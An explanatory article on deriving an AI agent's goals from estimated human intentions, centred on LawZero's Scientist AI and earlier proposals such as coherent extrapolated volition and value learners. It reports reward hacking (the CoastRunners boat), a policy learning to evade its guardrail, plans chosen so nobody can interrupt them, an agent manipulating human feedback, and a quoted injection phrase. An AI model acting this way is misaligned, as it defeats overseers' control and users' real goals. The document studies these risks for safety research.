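# Deriving an AI agent's goals from a world model's estimate of human intentions

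## What it means to infer a goal instead of writing one

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Developers usually set that goal directly. They write a rule that scores what the system does, or train a neural network to predict how people would score it, and then adjust the system until it scores well. Some AI safety proposals would set the goal indirectly. Developers would first build a world model, which assigns probabilities to statements about the world, including statements about people and the consequences of actions. The agent would then take its goal from the model's estimate of what people intend.

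One current version of this approach is the Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Two older lines of research are closely related. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that best explains a person's behaviour, and assistance games are mathematical models in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Much of the motivation for this research comes from goals that looked fine when someone wrote them down but turned out to be flawed.

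### A reward that nobody wanted satisfied

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions with a number. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and the training procedure shifts its policy towards whatever earned more reward. The procedure searches for the policy that maximises the expected value of

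r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. What the developers had in mind affects the result only so far as they managed to get it into the r's.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose written goal didn't match the intended one. In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed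 into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked as designed. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, in which developers add rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here the added rewards changed the best policy to going in circles, so a stronger learner would presumably have done the same thing more effectively.

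A mismatch like this between what someone formally rewarded and what they wanted is called misspecification. In a boat race, scoring the boat's position on the course looks like an easy fix, but broader tasks make the goal harder to specify. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to drafting a contract, where a foolproof text might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. They also argue that capability makes the problem worse. If a measurable objective B correlates with the desired objective A, optimising B improves A until the correlation breaks, after which further gains in B reduce A. A more capable agent gets further past that point. They propose a system that stays suitably uncertain about the world, including human intentions, and acts conservatively given that uncertainty.

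The OpenAI post had already suggested a similar approach as one possible remedy. An agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, which would reward finishing the race because finishing usually matters in racing games. But the post also warned that an agent that had learned from many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a setting where the stakes are much higher.

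Inferring a goal correctly also does not ensure that an agent will pursue it. In a toy experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers rewarded an agent if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

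The inference in these proposals is Bayesian. One starts with competing hypotheses and a probability for each before seeing the evidence: the prior. For each hypothesis one then asks how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities after taking the evidence into account. For a hypothesis h and data d,

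P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where the vertical bar means "given" and P(d), the overall probability of the data, does the rescaling.

The boat can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Let F be the hypothesis that the designer wants the boat to finish quickly, and S the hypothesis that the designer wants as many points as possible. Since the aim of a racing game is usually to finish quickly, the prior is 0.7 for F and 0.3 for S. The designer then says "get a high score", which has a probability of 0.5 under F and 0.9 under S. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.35 for F and 0.27 for S, so the posterior for F is 0.35 / 0.62, or about 0.56. Next the designer sees the boat circling and stops the run. If that has a probability of 0.9 under F and 0.1 under S, the posterior for F rises to about 0.92.

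The second update depends entirely on the assumption that designers stop runs they dislike. If this designer would have stopped the run at that moment anyway, because the booked computer time had run out, then the likelihoods are equal and F stays at 0.56. Any inference from words or behaviour to goals needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce what they say and do. The data cannot fully replace that assumption.

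LawZero's scheme applies the same rule to a vast set of statements in natural language. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the prior as P₀, the dataset of n examples as Dₙ, and the posterior as Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ). The 2025 paper describes a prior that favours short theories. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. To answer a question, the system would average the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still includes that prediction, whereas a system that commits to a single theory may miss it.

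Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that the posterior Pₙ can still be mistaken because of misspecification, a bad prior or too little data. A trained network also only approximates Pₙ, as closely as its computing budget allows. An estimate of what somebody wants can therefore be wrong even if it is "honest" in the paper's sense.

### Predicting and acting

A world model of this kind need not be an agent. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a predictor that takes in the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. The output is a forecast, and the system has no goal involving the weather. The same post also gives an example of how forecasting can turn into influencing the outcome. A footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result accurately can predict a defeat and then throw the game.

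Whether a system has goals of its own depends on its preferences and has little to do with its knowledge. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits agency into the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness. It calls a system goal-directed if the system favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning. A classifier that learns only to give high probability to the correct label is not, but would be if its developers gave one label double weight. The kind of training also matters. A reward-maximising agent raises its score by changing the world, while training a predictor changes only the predictor's internal parameters, to fit a fixed dataset. A predictor can therefore forecast in detail what schemers, chess engines and anxious customers will do without sharing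 any of their aims. This may not hold for a large trained network, so LawZero has to argue that it does.

Nobody disputes that a predictor can easily become part of an agent. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described asking the predictor how probable it is that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A system that repeats this query for every available action and carries out the best one is an agent, whether or not the predictor itself counts as one. The 2026 paper places the agency in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that queries the predictor, uses the answers, and can at least be read by people.

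### Five things "what people want" can mean

An agent that infers its goal from a person's intentions needs to know which question to ask, because "What does this person want?" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020) separates these meanings in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Suppose a woman types to a software assistant, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday."

| The agent serves her | Gabriel's definition: the agent does… | What it might book |
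|---|---|---|
| Instruction | what she instructs it to do | The lowest fare on sale, with two changes and a night on an airport floor |
| Expressed intention | what she intends it to do | A cheap flight that arrives in time for the dinner she mentioned |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour reveals she prefers | A dearer flight with extra legroom, because she has paid for it on her last eight trips |
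| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | A Thursday flight, because of a Friday strike she hasn't heard about |
| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | Nothing, because she is ill and deep in debt |

Each booking is defensible, but each would disappoint her on at least one other reading. The oldest of these worries is the gap between what a person instructs an agent to do and what they intend. Gabriel's examples are the CoastRunners boat and King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Closing this gap is already hard, because an agent may need a broad grasp of language, culture and institutions to work out what someone meant by a short sentence.

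People sometimes form intentions on bad information or intend harm, and an agent that served intentions perfectly would serve those too. Watching what people do instead of what they say doesn't solve this, because people also act from addiction or a heavy bias towards the present, and some of their preferences are malicious. Gabriel also takes up the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less, so an agent trained on their choices would treat the effects of deprivation as their tastes. Behaviour also gives little or no evidence of what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies.

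Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but nobody can observe them, and someone has to choose the correction. A fully informed person can also still want to hurt herself or others. An assistant that follows a person's interests handles self-harm better, but in the Lisbon case it refuses to book a flight. Interests are also not enough morally, since, as Gabriel notes, stealing may be in my interest without my being entitled to do it. His sixth target is values, meaning that the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He favours principles that combine the other targets.

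*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that alignment research rarely distinguishes explicitly between values and preferences, and often names desires and intentions as goals too. The choice of method can determine the target without anyone deciding on it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning falls under revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases are closer to informed preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose dropping preferences as the target altogether. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go, and that an assistant should follow the norms of its role.

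Intention here means what a person is trying to bring about by an instruction or action (the second row of the table), as distinct from their literal words, wider preferences and interests. It is a sensible first target because the person's words are direct evidence of it and the person can correct mistakes. It is not sufficient on its own, which may be why Bengio's question in the interview included a safety goal alongside the user's.

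### The scheme in four steps

Put together, the proposals share an outline.

1. Somebody gathers evidence about people: instructions, conversations, choices, corrections, or most of the written record. Very little of it is direct. Bengio's own example of something without ground truth, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is "what people actually want"; usually there are only things that people said, and they often contradict one another.
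2. A world model turns the evidence D into a posterior P(g | D) over the goals g that a person might have in mind.
3. A decision rule turns the posterior into choices. One simple rule gives each action a a score, the sum over all goals of P(g | D) × P(a achieves g | D), picks the highest, and does nothing if the estimated probability of harm is above a set limit.
4. An agent follows the rule.

In this outline, no one writes the goal itself, but people choose the evidence, the prior and the human model, decide which of Gabriel's targets g stands for, and write the rule in step 3. Gabriel argues that learning values from examples in general still requires deciding whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out sociopaths, so the moral question "returns in different guises".

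Two questions remain. The first is whether the uncertainty left after step 2 makes the agent defer, which means letting a person decide by asking, waiting, or accepting correction or shutdown. When the boat designer's goal has a probability of 0.56, a quick question seems well worth the delay. At 0.92 this is less obvious, and an agent that always acts on the most likely goal would not ask in either case. The second question is where the inference can go wrong, and whether an agent acting on a badly inferred goal is any safer than one circling a lagoon for points.

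## The Scientist AI plan for building an agent on a predictor

LawZero has worked out its Predictor in some detail but has only outlined the agent that would use it. Both depend on how LawZero prepares the training text.

### Labelling speech and fact

An ordinary language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and people write to persuade, to please and to get their way. Bengio and colleagues suspect that a model trained this way picks up human drives such as self-preservation. In their 2026 paper, they propose to change the training data first. A program would rewrite every record as one of two kinds, a step they call contextualisation. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records that a named source said certain words at a certain time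 and place. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records that the website made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

The method also handles moral claims and words that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!". Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true at all, but recording that a particular person said it doesn't require settling that question. Instructions are handled the same way, so if a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a report that the page contains them. The authors expect this to give partial protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI will read.

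Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would label whole sources rather than individual sentences. The verified records would come mostly from mathematics, program runs and scientific data, so they would contain almost nothing about what people want. He said their purpose is to teach the network the form of a claim about the world, as opposed to a report of speech. People could then ask questions about psychology or politics in the same form. The 2026 paper lists what the rewriting program must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm.

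### Intentions as hidden causes

The Predictor, written Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the posterior Pₙ. Since x and y are in natural language, y can be "she wants to arrive before dinner", which no record in the data will ever confirm directly. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor has to treat them as latent variables, which are hidden facts that would help to explain the records.

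A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might be relevant to a question, and Q estimates their probabilities. The system can then average its answer over several sampled explanations. For example, with invented numbers, suppose the woman from the previous section wants the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, which lands at ten. She has mentioned a dinner, so Q assigns a probability of 0.8 to the statement that she has to be there by eight. The flight has a 0.05 chance of serving her purpose if she has to be there by eight, and a 0.9 chance if she doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, so a program that queries Q about her purpose would probably look at other flights.

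When somebody is recorded as claiming x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the hidden facts it considers. The plan has no equivalent rule for intentions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave a writer's intentions as an example of what might cause a sentence to be written, but said that the system should discover such causes on its own. The rule about claims does not seem to cover a bare instruction like "book me the cheapest flight" either, because it contains no claim. The plan therefore relies on intentions being good explanations of what people say, and on training to discover them. This is plausible, since people often explain each other this way, but training may not find these explanations.

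Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the Scientist AI plan measures Q's accuracy against Pₙ. The statement "Pₙ gives this intention a probability below 0.9" is either true or false, because the data and the prior fix Pₙ mathematically. More computing power should therefore bring Q closer to Pₙ, though not necessarily to what the woman wants.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Researchers have long considered building "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described a flaw in the usual idea of using reinforcement learning to train an oracle to predict well. A system that maximises its future accuracy has a reason to make the world easier to predict, and in the extreme case, a world without people would be easier to predict.

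LawZero's alternative is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens after somebody uses its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and less obvious feedback, such as choosing between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Developers may still add those outcomes as ordinary records to the dataset for a new training run.

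The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. If voters trust an election forecast and back whoever it names, several different forecasts could come true. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of an answer as an intervention, written do(·), which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. A consistent forecast q satisfies

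q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

If several values of q satisfy the equation, the scaffold picks one by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the value with the lowest predicted harm.

The formal definition requires the Predictor to treat certain interchangeable futures alike, and a toy example shows its limits. A counter moves left or right along a number line, and the released forecasts can change the odds of each step. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must come with a mirror-image pull towards −5. It could still steer the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much protection this gives in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

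### What a network has worked out and what a person would say

A network trained on human text may compute internally that a bridge is unsafe but, when asked, output what the bridge's owner would say. The problem of getting the network to report what it computed is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center described it in 2021, and it also plays a part in their proposal for defining an agent's utility function. Developers can't solve this just by training on correct answers, because nobody has those answers for the questions that matter most.

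The tags are LawZero's main response. From the beginning, training would separate questions about speech, such as "What would she say she wants?", from questions in factual form, such as "What does she want?" Bengio said in the interview that the ELK problem, as researchers usually study it, has unnamed latent variables, so nobody knows where in the network to look. In the Scientist AI, the latent variables are English sentences. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the result as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

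The 2026 paper describes ELK as only partly solved, because information that the network cannot put into words remains inaccessible. The paper also considers a hidden optimiser in the network's weights, which might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It argues that such a network would be very rare among those that training could produce.

In the predictor's factual statements about intentions, "she wants the cheap flight" might come to mean "most observers would say that she wants the cheap flight". The plan's answer to this worry is that a deviant meaning would have to fit all the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements connected with a statement, which would require a longer and therefore less probable theory. This is fairly convincing for "this compound is toxic", because laboratory results determine the meaning. It is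 less convincing for statements about what people want, because most of the evidence is what people say, and the two meanings agree in almost every case.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether a distinction learned from mathematics and hard science would carry over to psychology. Bengio answered that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be a safe way to fail. But a network that had learned the observers' meaning could be very confident while answering the wrong question. Bengio and colleagues treat the carry-over to psychology as an empirical premise and suggest testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in their tag, but their paper is theoretical and contains no such test.

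### From questions to actions

Let G be the user's goal and H a harmful event, which the user and the designers state in ordinary language. Bengio's question about an action a in context c, which the scaffold would put to the Predictor, then becomes

Q(G and not H | c, do(a)).

The formula goes no further than the interview, and the 2026 paper contains no rule for choosing an agent's actions.

The wording of G determines which of Gabriel's targets the agent follows. "A ticket at the lowest fare has been bought" makes it follow the woman's instruction, "she has got what she had in mind" her intention, and "she would approve if she knew about the strike" her informed preferences. The Predictor can estimate a probability for any of these. Its posterior covers both how to read a sentence and what a particular person probably has in mind. The plan does not include or need a complete theory of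 human values.

A single combined probability also lets a higher chance of success make up for a higher chance of harm. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.95 and causes harm with probability 0.04, while action B succeeds with probability 0.80 and causes harm with probability 0.001. If success and harm are independent, the probability of succeeding without harm is 0.912 for A and about 0.799 for B, so the agent picks A even though it is forty times as likely to cause harm. A separate limit on the probability of harm could rule A out, which is one reason to have a guardrail as well.

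### Two versions of the guardrail

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. People write a safety rule in ordinary language. The Scientist AI generates a distribution over plausible readings of the rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

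Suppose the rule is "do not share the customer's private data", and a booking program is about to send the customer's passport number to a small airline. With probability 0.7, "share" means publish, and then the chance of a violation is 0.01. With probability 0.3, it means give to anyone the customer hasn't named, and then the chance is 0.9. The weighted average chance of a violation is 0.277. But the chance of violating at least one plausible reading is at least 0.9, so a minority reading can block the action on its own. Somebody still has to decide how improbable a reading must be before it can be ignored, and the plan gives no cut-off.

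The 2026 version compares acting with abstaining. Designers fix a harmful event H in ordinary language, and for each answer that the system might release, the guardrail computes

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain)),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p. If Δ is at least α, the system withholds the answer. Raising the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a Δ of about 0.69, while raising it from 0.500 to 0.501 gives only 0.004. With α at 0.1, the guardrail would block the former and allow the latter, although both add the same 0.001. The rule is therefore strict where harm is rare and lenient where it is already likely.

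In this version, Q averages over the readings of H rather than testing each one separately. Bengio had proposed a more cautious rule in 2024, based on the worst plausible theory. Averaging loses less caution than one might expect because Δ is a difference in log-odds. In the passport case, if abstaining carries a risk of 0.001 and sending the number carries 0.277, Δ is about 5.9, far above any strict limit. Even a reading with a probability of one in a thousand, under which harm is certain, would roughly double a baseline risk of 0.001 and produce a Δ of 0.69.

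Bengio and colleagues note two conditions for this to work. First, withholding an answer must be the safe option. It may not be for a medical alarm, and an agent would need a conservative default action instead of silence. Second, the whole deployment must stay below a separate limit on the total, because many small increases can add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and the effects accumulated, the odds would grow roughly 20,000-fold. They say that developers must check or assume that the limits on individual answers keep the system below the total limit.

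The 2025 paper mentions that the guardrail can pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to a person. Uncertainty about harm triggers this deference, whereas uncertainty about what the user wants only lowers the scores of the candidate actions. The scaffold would ask the user what she meant only if somebody had programmed it to, or if asking was one of the available actions and scored highest.

### One network for the policy and the guardrail

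If one team trains an agent's policy by reinforcement learning and another supplies the guardrail, the policy may learn to get past the guardrail. Every neural network makes errors, and a capable policy could find the situations where the guardrail wrongly gives a low probability of harm. In the interview, Bengio compared this to jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get around an AI's safety training.

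His solution is to train both together, as one network that can be queried for the probability of actions (the policy) or of harm (the guardrail). The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. Developers who control both parts could then avoid optimising the policy hard where the harm estimates are unreliable. Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics gives the agent an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a randomly initialised network would reach only by incredible luck. Neither the interview nor the July paper contains the derivation.

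Putting the policy and the guardrail in one network removes much of the guardrail's independence, a drawback that the interview only touches on. Discussing companies that use a model to monitor itself, Wiblin said that a Scientist AI would at least be an independent judge because its developers would build it so differently, and Bengio agreed. But if the policy and the guardrail share a network that has learned the wrong meaning of "private data", both will make the same mistake. Joint training may stop the policy from exploiting the guardrail's errors, but it helps less with errors that they share, unless the network's estimates reflect its uncertainty.

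### What the guarantee covers

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the July paper as a formal safety case for the Scientist AI. The central theorem is narrower and concerns only the Predictor. The danger it addresses is that training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, so that the guardrail lets a harmful plan through. At every step of training,

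probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

The theorem is simple algebra, so the argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which takes 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be hard to defend, since a single wrong idea about what harms people could produce thousands of wrong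 judgements at once. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare and that training would not favour it. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

The theorem measures harm by the model's own posterior, Pₙ, and the authors leave open whether Pₙ captures the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An agent that acts in good faith on a misreading of what its user wants would often be making this kind of mistake. The authors leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work.

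They also leave open how to choose H, which they call a very difficult normative question. In their view, a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They add that H need not be perfect for their purposes, since it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but less so for an agent that searches for actions with a high chance of G and a low chance of H. Such an agent can rate an action as ideal even if it does damage that H doesn't cover.

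### Objections to making the predictor an agent

Wiblin recalled an early criticism of the plan, that an oracle would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that LawZero intends to make that conversion while preserving the Predictor's safety properties. The main dispute is whether those properties would survive, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave a reason to doubt it. They wrote that if people ask the system for plans, the risks of instrumental goals could return even without a reward function. Instrumental goals are subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal. A Predictor with no preferences could correctly predict that a plan is more likely to succeed if nobody can interrupt it, and a scaffold that picks the most promising plan would then pick one that nobody can interrupt.

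One reply in the Scientist AI plan is to ask about a hypothetical world in which the AI's output has no effect. This works better for forecasts than for plans, because the point of asking about a plan is to learn what it would do. The other reply is to reject proposals that conflict with a safety rule or depend on nearly impossible premises, but this relies mostly on the guardrail.

Searching through many actions also makes rare errors matter more. Under the accuracy argument in the 2026 paper, confident mistakes become rare across the questions the system typically receives, but the paper acknowledges that some will remain. Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates one action in 10,000 as both safe and highly effective. A person who asks about ten actions will probably never encounter one of these errors, but an agent that examines 50,000 can expect about five, and they will be near the top of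 its list. Bengio's answer is the jointly trained policy with its estimates of uncertainty, so the response to this objection, too, depends on work that LawZero has not published.

Other critics expect instead that a system built this way won't be capable enough to compete. Wiblin noted that early language models contained a great deal of knowledge but were poor at navigating web pages until they had much more training. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, without practising by trial and error itself. Bengio and colleagues add that a scaffold could use search engines and other tools if the results are used only to improve the current answer. They rule out training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions, because that would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance removes. LawZero has not yet shown that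 an agent can be capable enough without such training.

Fornasiere and colleagues also point out that people can make an ordinary language model behave like an agent by giving it text that sets up a goal, because the model learned to imitate text written by agents. For a public version of the Scientist AI, they suggest requiring users to ask questions in factual form and barring questions about how agents would behave. Without the second restriction, someone could ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. A goal-inferring agent's scaffold couldn't fully comply with that restriction, because it has to query the predictor about what the user means and how she will react.

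Work published since July has covered only the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper from September, describes an agentic scaffold that might propose installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty before anything runs. Searches in early December 2026 found no LawZero paper on the agentic version. Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that this version might take "more years than months" and would need about as much computing power as the leading companies' models, which LawZero could not afford alone. He also said that the mathematical guarantees require training a network from scratch. LawZero's early prototypes may adapt existing language models, which would be much cheaper but would give up those guarantees.

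## Earlier proposals that define the goal by reference to human judgement

In LawZero's plan, someone still has to put the user's goal and the harms to avoid into words. An older family of proposals tries to avoid even that by defining the goal as whatever some process involving people would conclude, and leaving the machine to work out what that conclusion would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the typical case of an AI whose values are whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

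A machine whose goal is defined by human judgement has a task similar to one that executors sometimes face. Suppose a man writes in his will that his executor should do with the house whatever his sister would decide if she had read a certain box of letters. She is too ill to read them, but an executor who knows her well can read the letters and make a fair guess at her decision, even though the will doesn't specify what should happen to the house. The proposals differ in whose judgement defines the goal, what that person gets to know, and how much the machine must be able to guess.

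### What humanity would want if it knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A respects his decision. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, which is close to what Gabriel calls an informed preference. A procedure that Yudkowsky calls the dynamic would estimate Fred's volition from a readout of his brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, together with anything else the AI knows, such as where the diamond is.

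Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, so far as those wishes agree. No such people need ever exist, because the AI would extrapolate from actual people, estimating what would happen if, say, somebody inserted new knowledge into a person's mind or had them sit and think for a year. Yudkowsky wanted this to be a question of fact that ordinary Bayesian reasoning could answer. An approximate answer might be enough, such as 99 per cent confidence that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78 and 82 per cent of people in agreement on some proposal.

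Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes less. *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. All three should weaken a "yes" to a plan faster than a "no", so that distant future selves can veto a plan more easily than they can order one. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. The AI defers here because it is uncertain, but Yudkowsky made this a rule rather than deriving it from the uncertainty.

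The main objection is that people may not be good enough. If 80 per cent of humanity stayed selfish even after extrapolation, they could vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Yudkowsky accepts this as "a real possibility". He won't write a bill of rights into the procedure, because the programmers would then impose their own morality on everyone, and he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. That judge would have a hard job because, as Yudkowsky points out, Americans in 1800 would have found much of America in 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral progress.

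Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, is more cautious and recommends against giving this goal to the first advanced AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead. A 2023 note there, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, also accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one method of combining people's wishes, in which people bargain and, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly all the resources in exchange for not doing harm.

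### A probability for every candidate goal

Yudkowsky described his procedure in prose. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a formula for a much simpler agent, the value learner. It starts with many candidate utility functions U, each of which scores a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The designers supply a rule, P(U | h), for how probable each candidate is given a history. The agent then gives an action a the score

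Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

and picks the action with the highest score. In words, it considers every way the future could go after a, and judges each future by the goals that would seem probable at the end of it.

An agent has a reason to find out what its goal is if it judges each possible history by the probabilities it would assign to its goals after that history. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's agent, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking the customer's location subtracts 0.1. If the drone checks, finds the customer at home and flies there, that history is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 under its present fifty-fifty mixture of goals, less than the 0.5 for flying somewhere without checking. The same history is worth 0.9 under the probabilities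 the drone would have after checking, so a value learner checks.

An agent that judges by its future beliefs might try to arrange convenient ones. Dewey argues that no action can raise the expected probability of any candidate utility function if the probabilities are well behaved. Ordinary evidence works the same way, since anyone who expects a test to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident. *Value learners & wireheading* replies that this helps only if the designers understand and trust the whole rule. The inner sum in the formula depends only on h, so the agent in effect has one fixed utility function with the learning built in. If the rule takes people's feedback at face value and the agent can influence those people, it may score higher by changing their minds than by serving them. The essay's test is to imagine a button that rewrites human brains and ask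 whether the agent would gain by pressing it.

The essay suggests that the agent could avoid this by planning with a deliberately false model in which its actions don't affect the feedback. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, derives conditions under which agents have this kind of motive and constructs an "indifferent" agent without it. Another problem is that real machines can only approximate Dewey's formula. An agent that looks ten steps ahead would prefer its successor at the next step to look only nine ahead, so that the successor doesn't sacrifice outcomes within the original ten steps for something later. Approximation therefore gives the agent a reason to tamper with itself that the exact formula does not.

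### A simulated person with unlimited time

Dewey left the designers to write P(U | h), which is most of the problem. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to define a complete goal precisely. Christiano did not consider this goal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

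One proposal defines the AI's goal through a process that starts with brain-imaging data from one person. A brute-force search finds a mathematical model, H, that explains the data. The process then places H in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and lets it think for as long as necessary. Finally, the process outputs a number, which the AI's goal is to maximise. Nobody has to run the process, because it only serves to define the goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the idea in one line, defining the utility of a world as how good a given person would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

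An action the AI takes today can change the output of the imaginary computation, because the simulated person has enough computing power to simulate the AI too. They can look at what it does and return a high number if they approve. So the AI has to predict what this person would think of its behaviour.

In the discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, readers questioned whether a machine could pursue a number it could never compute. Christiano hoped the machine would need only sensible beliefs about the number. If people can tell that the simulated person would not reward torture, an AI as intelligent as they are can tell too, perhaps by watching people or asking them.

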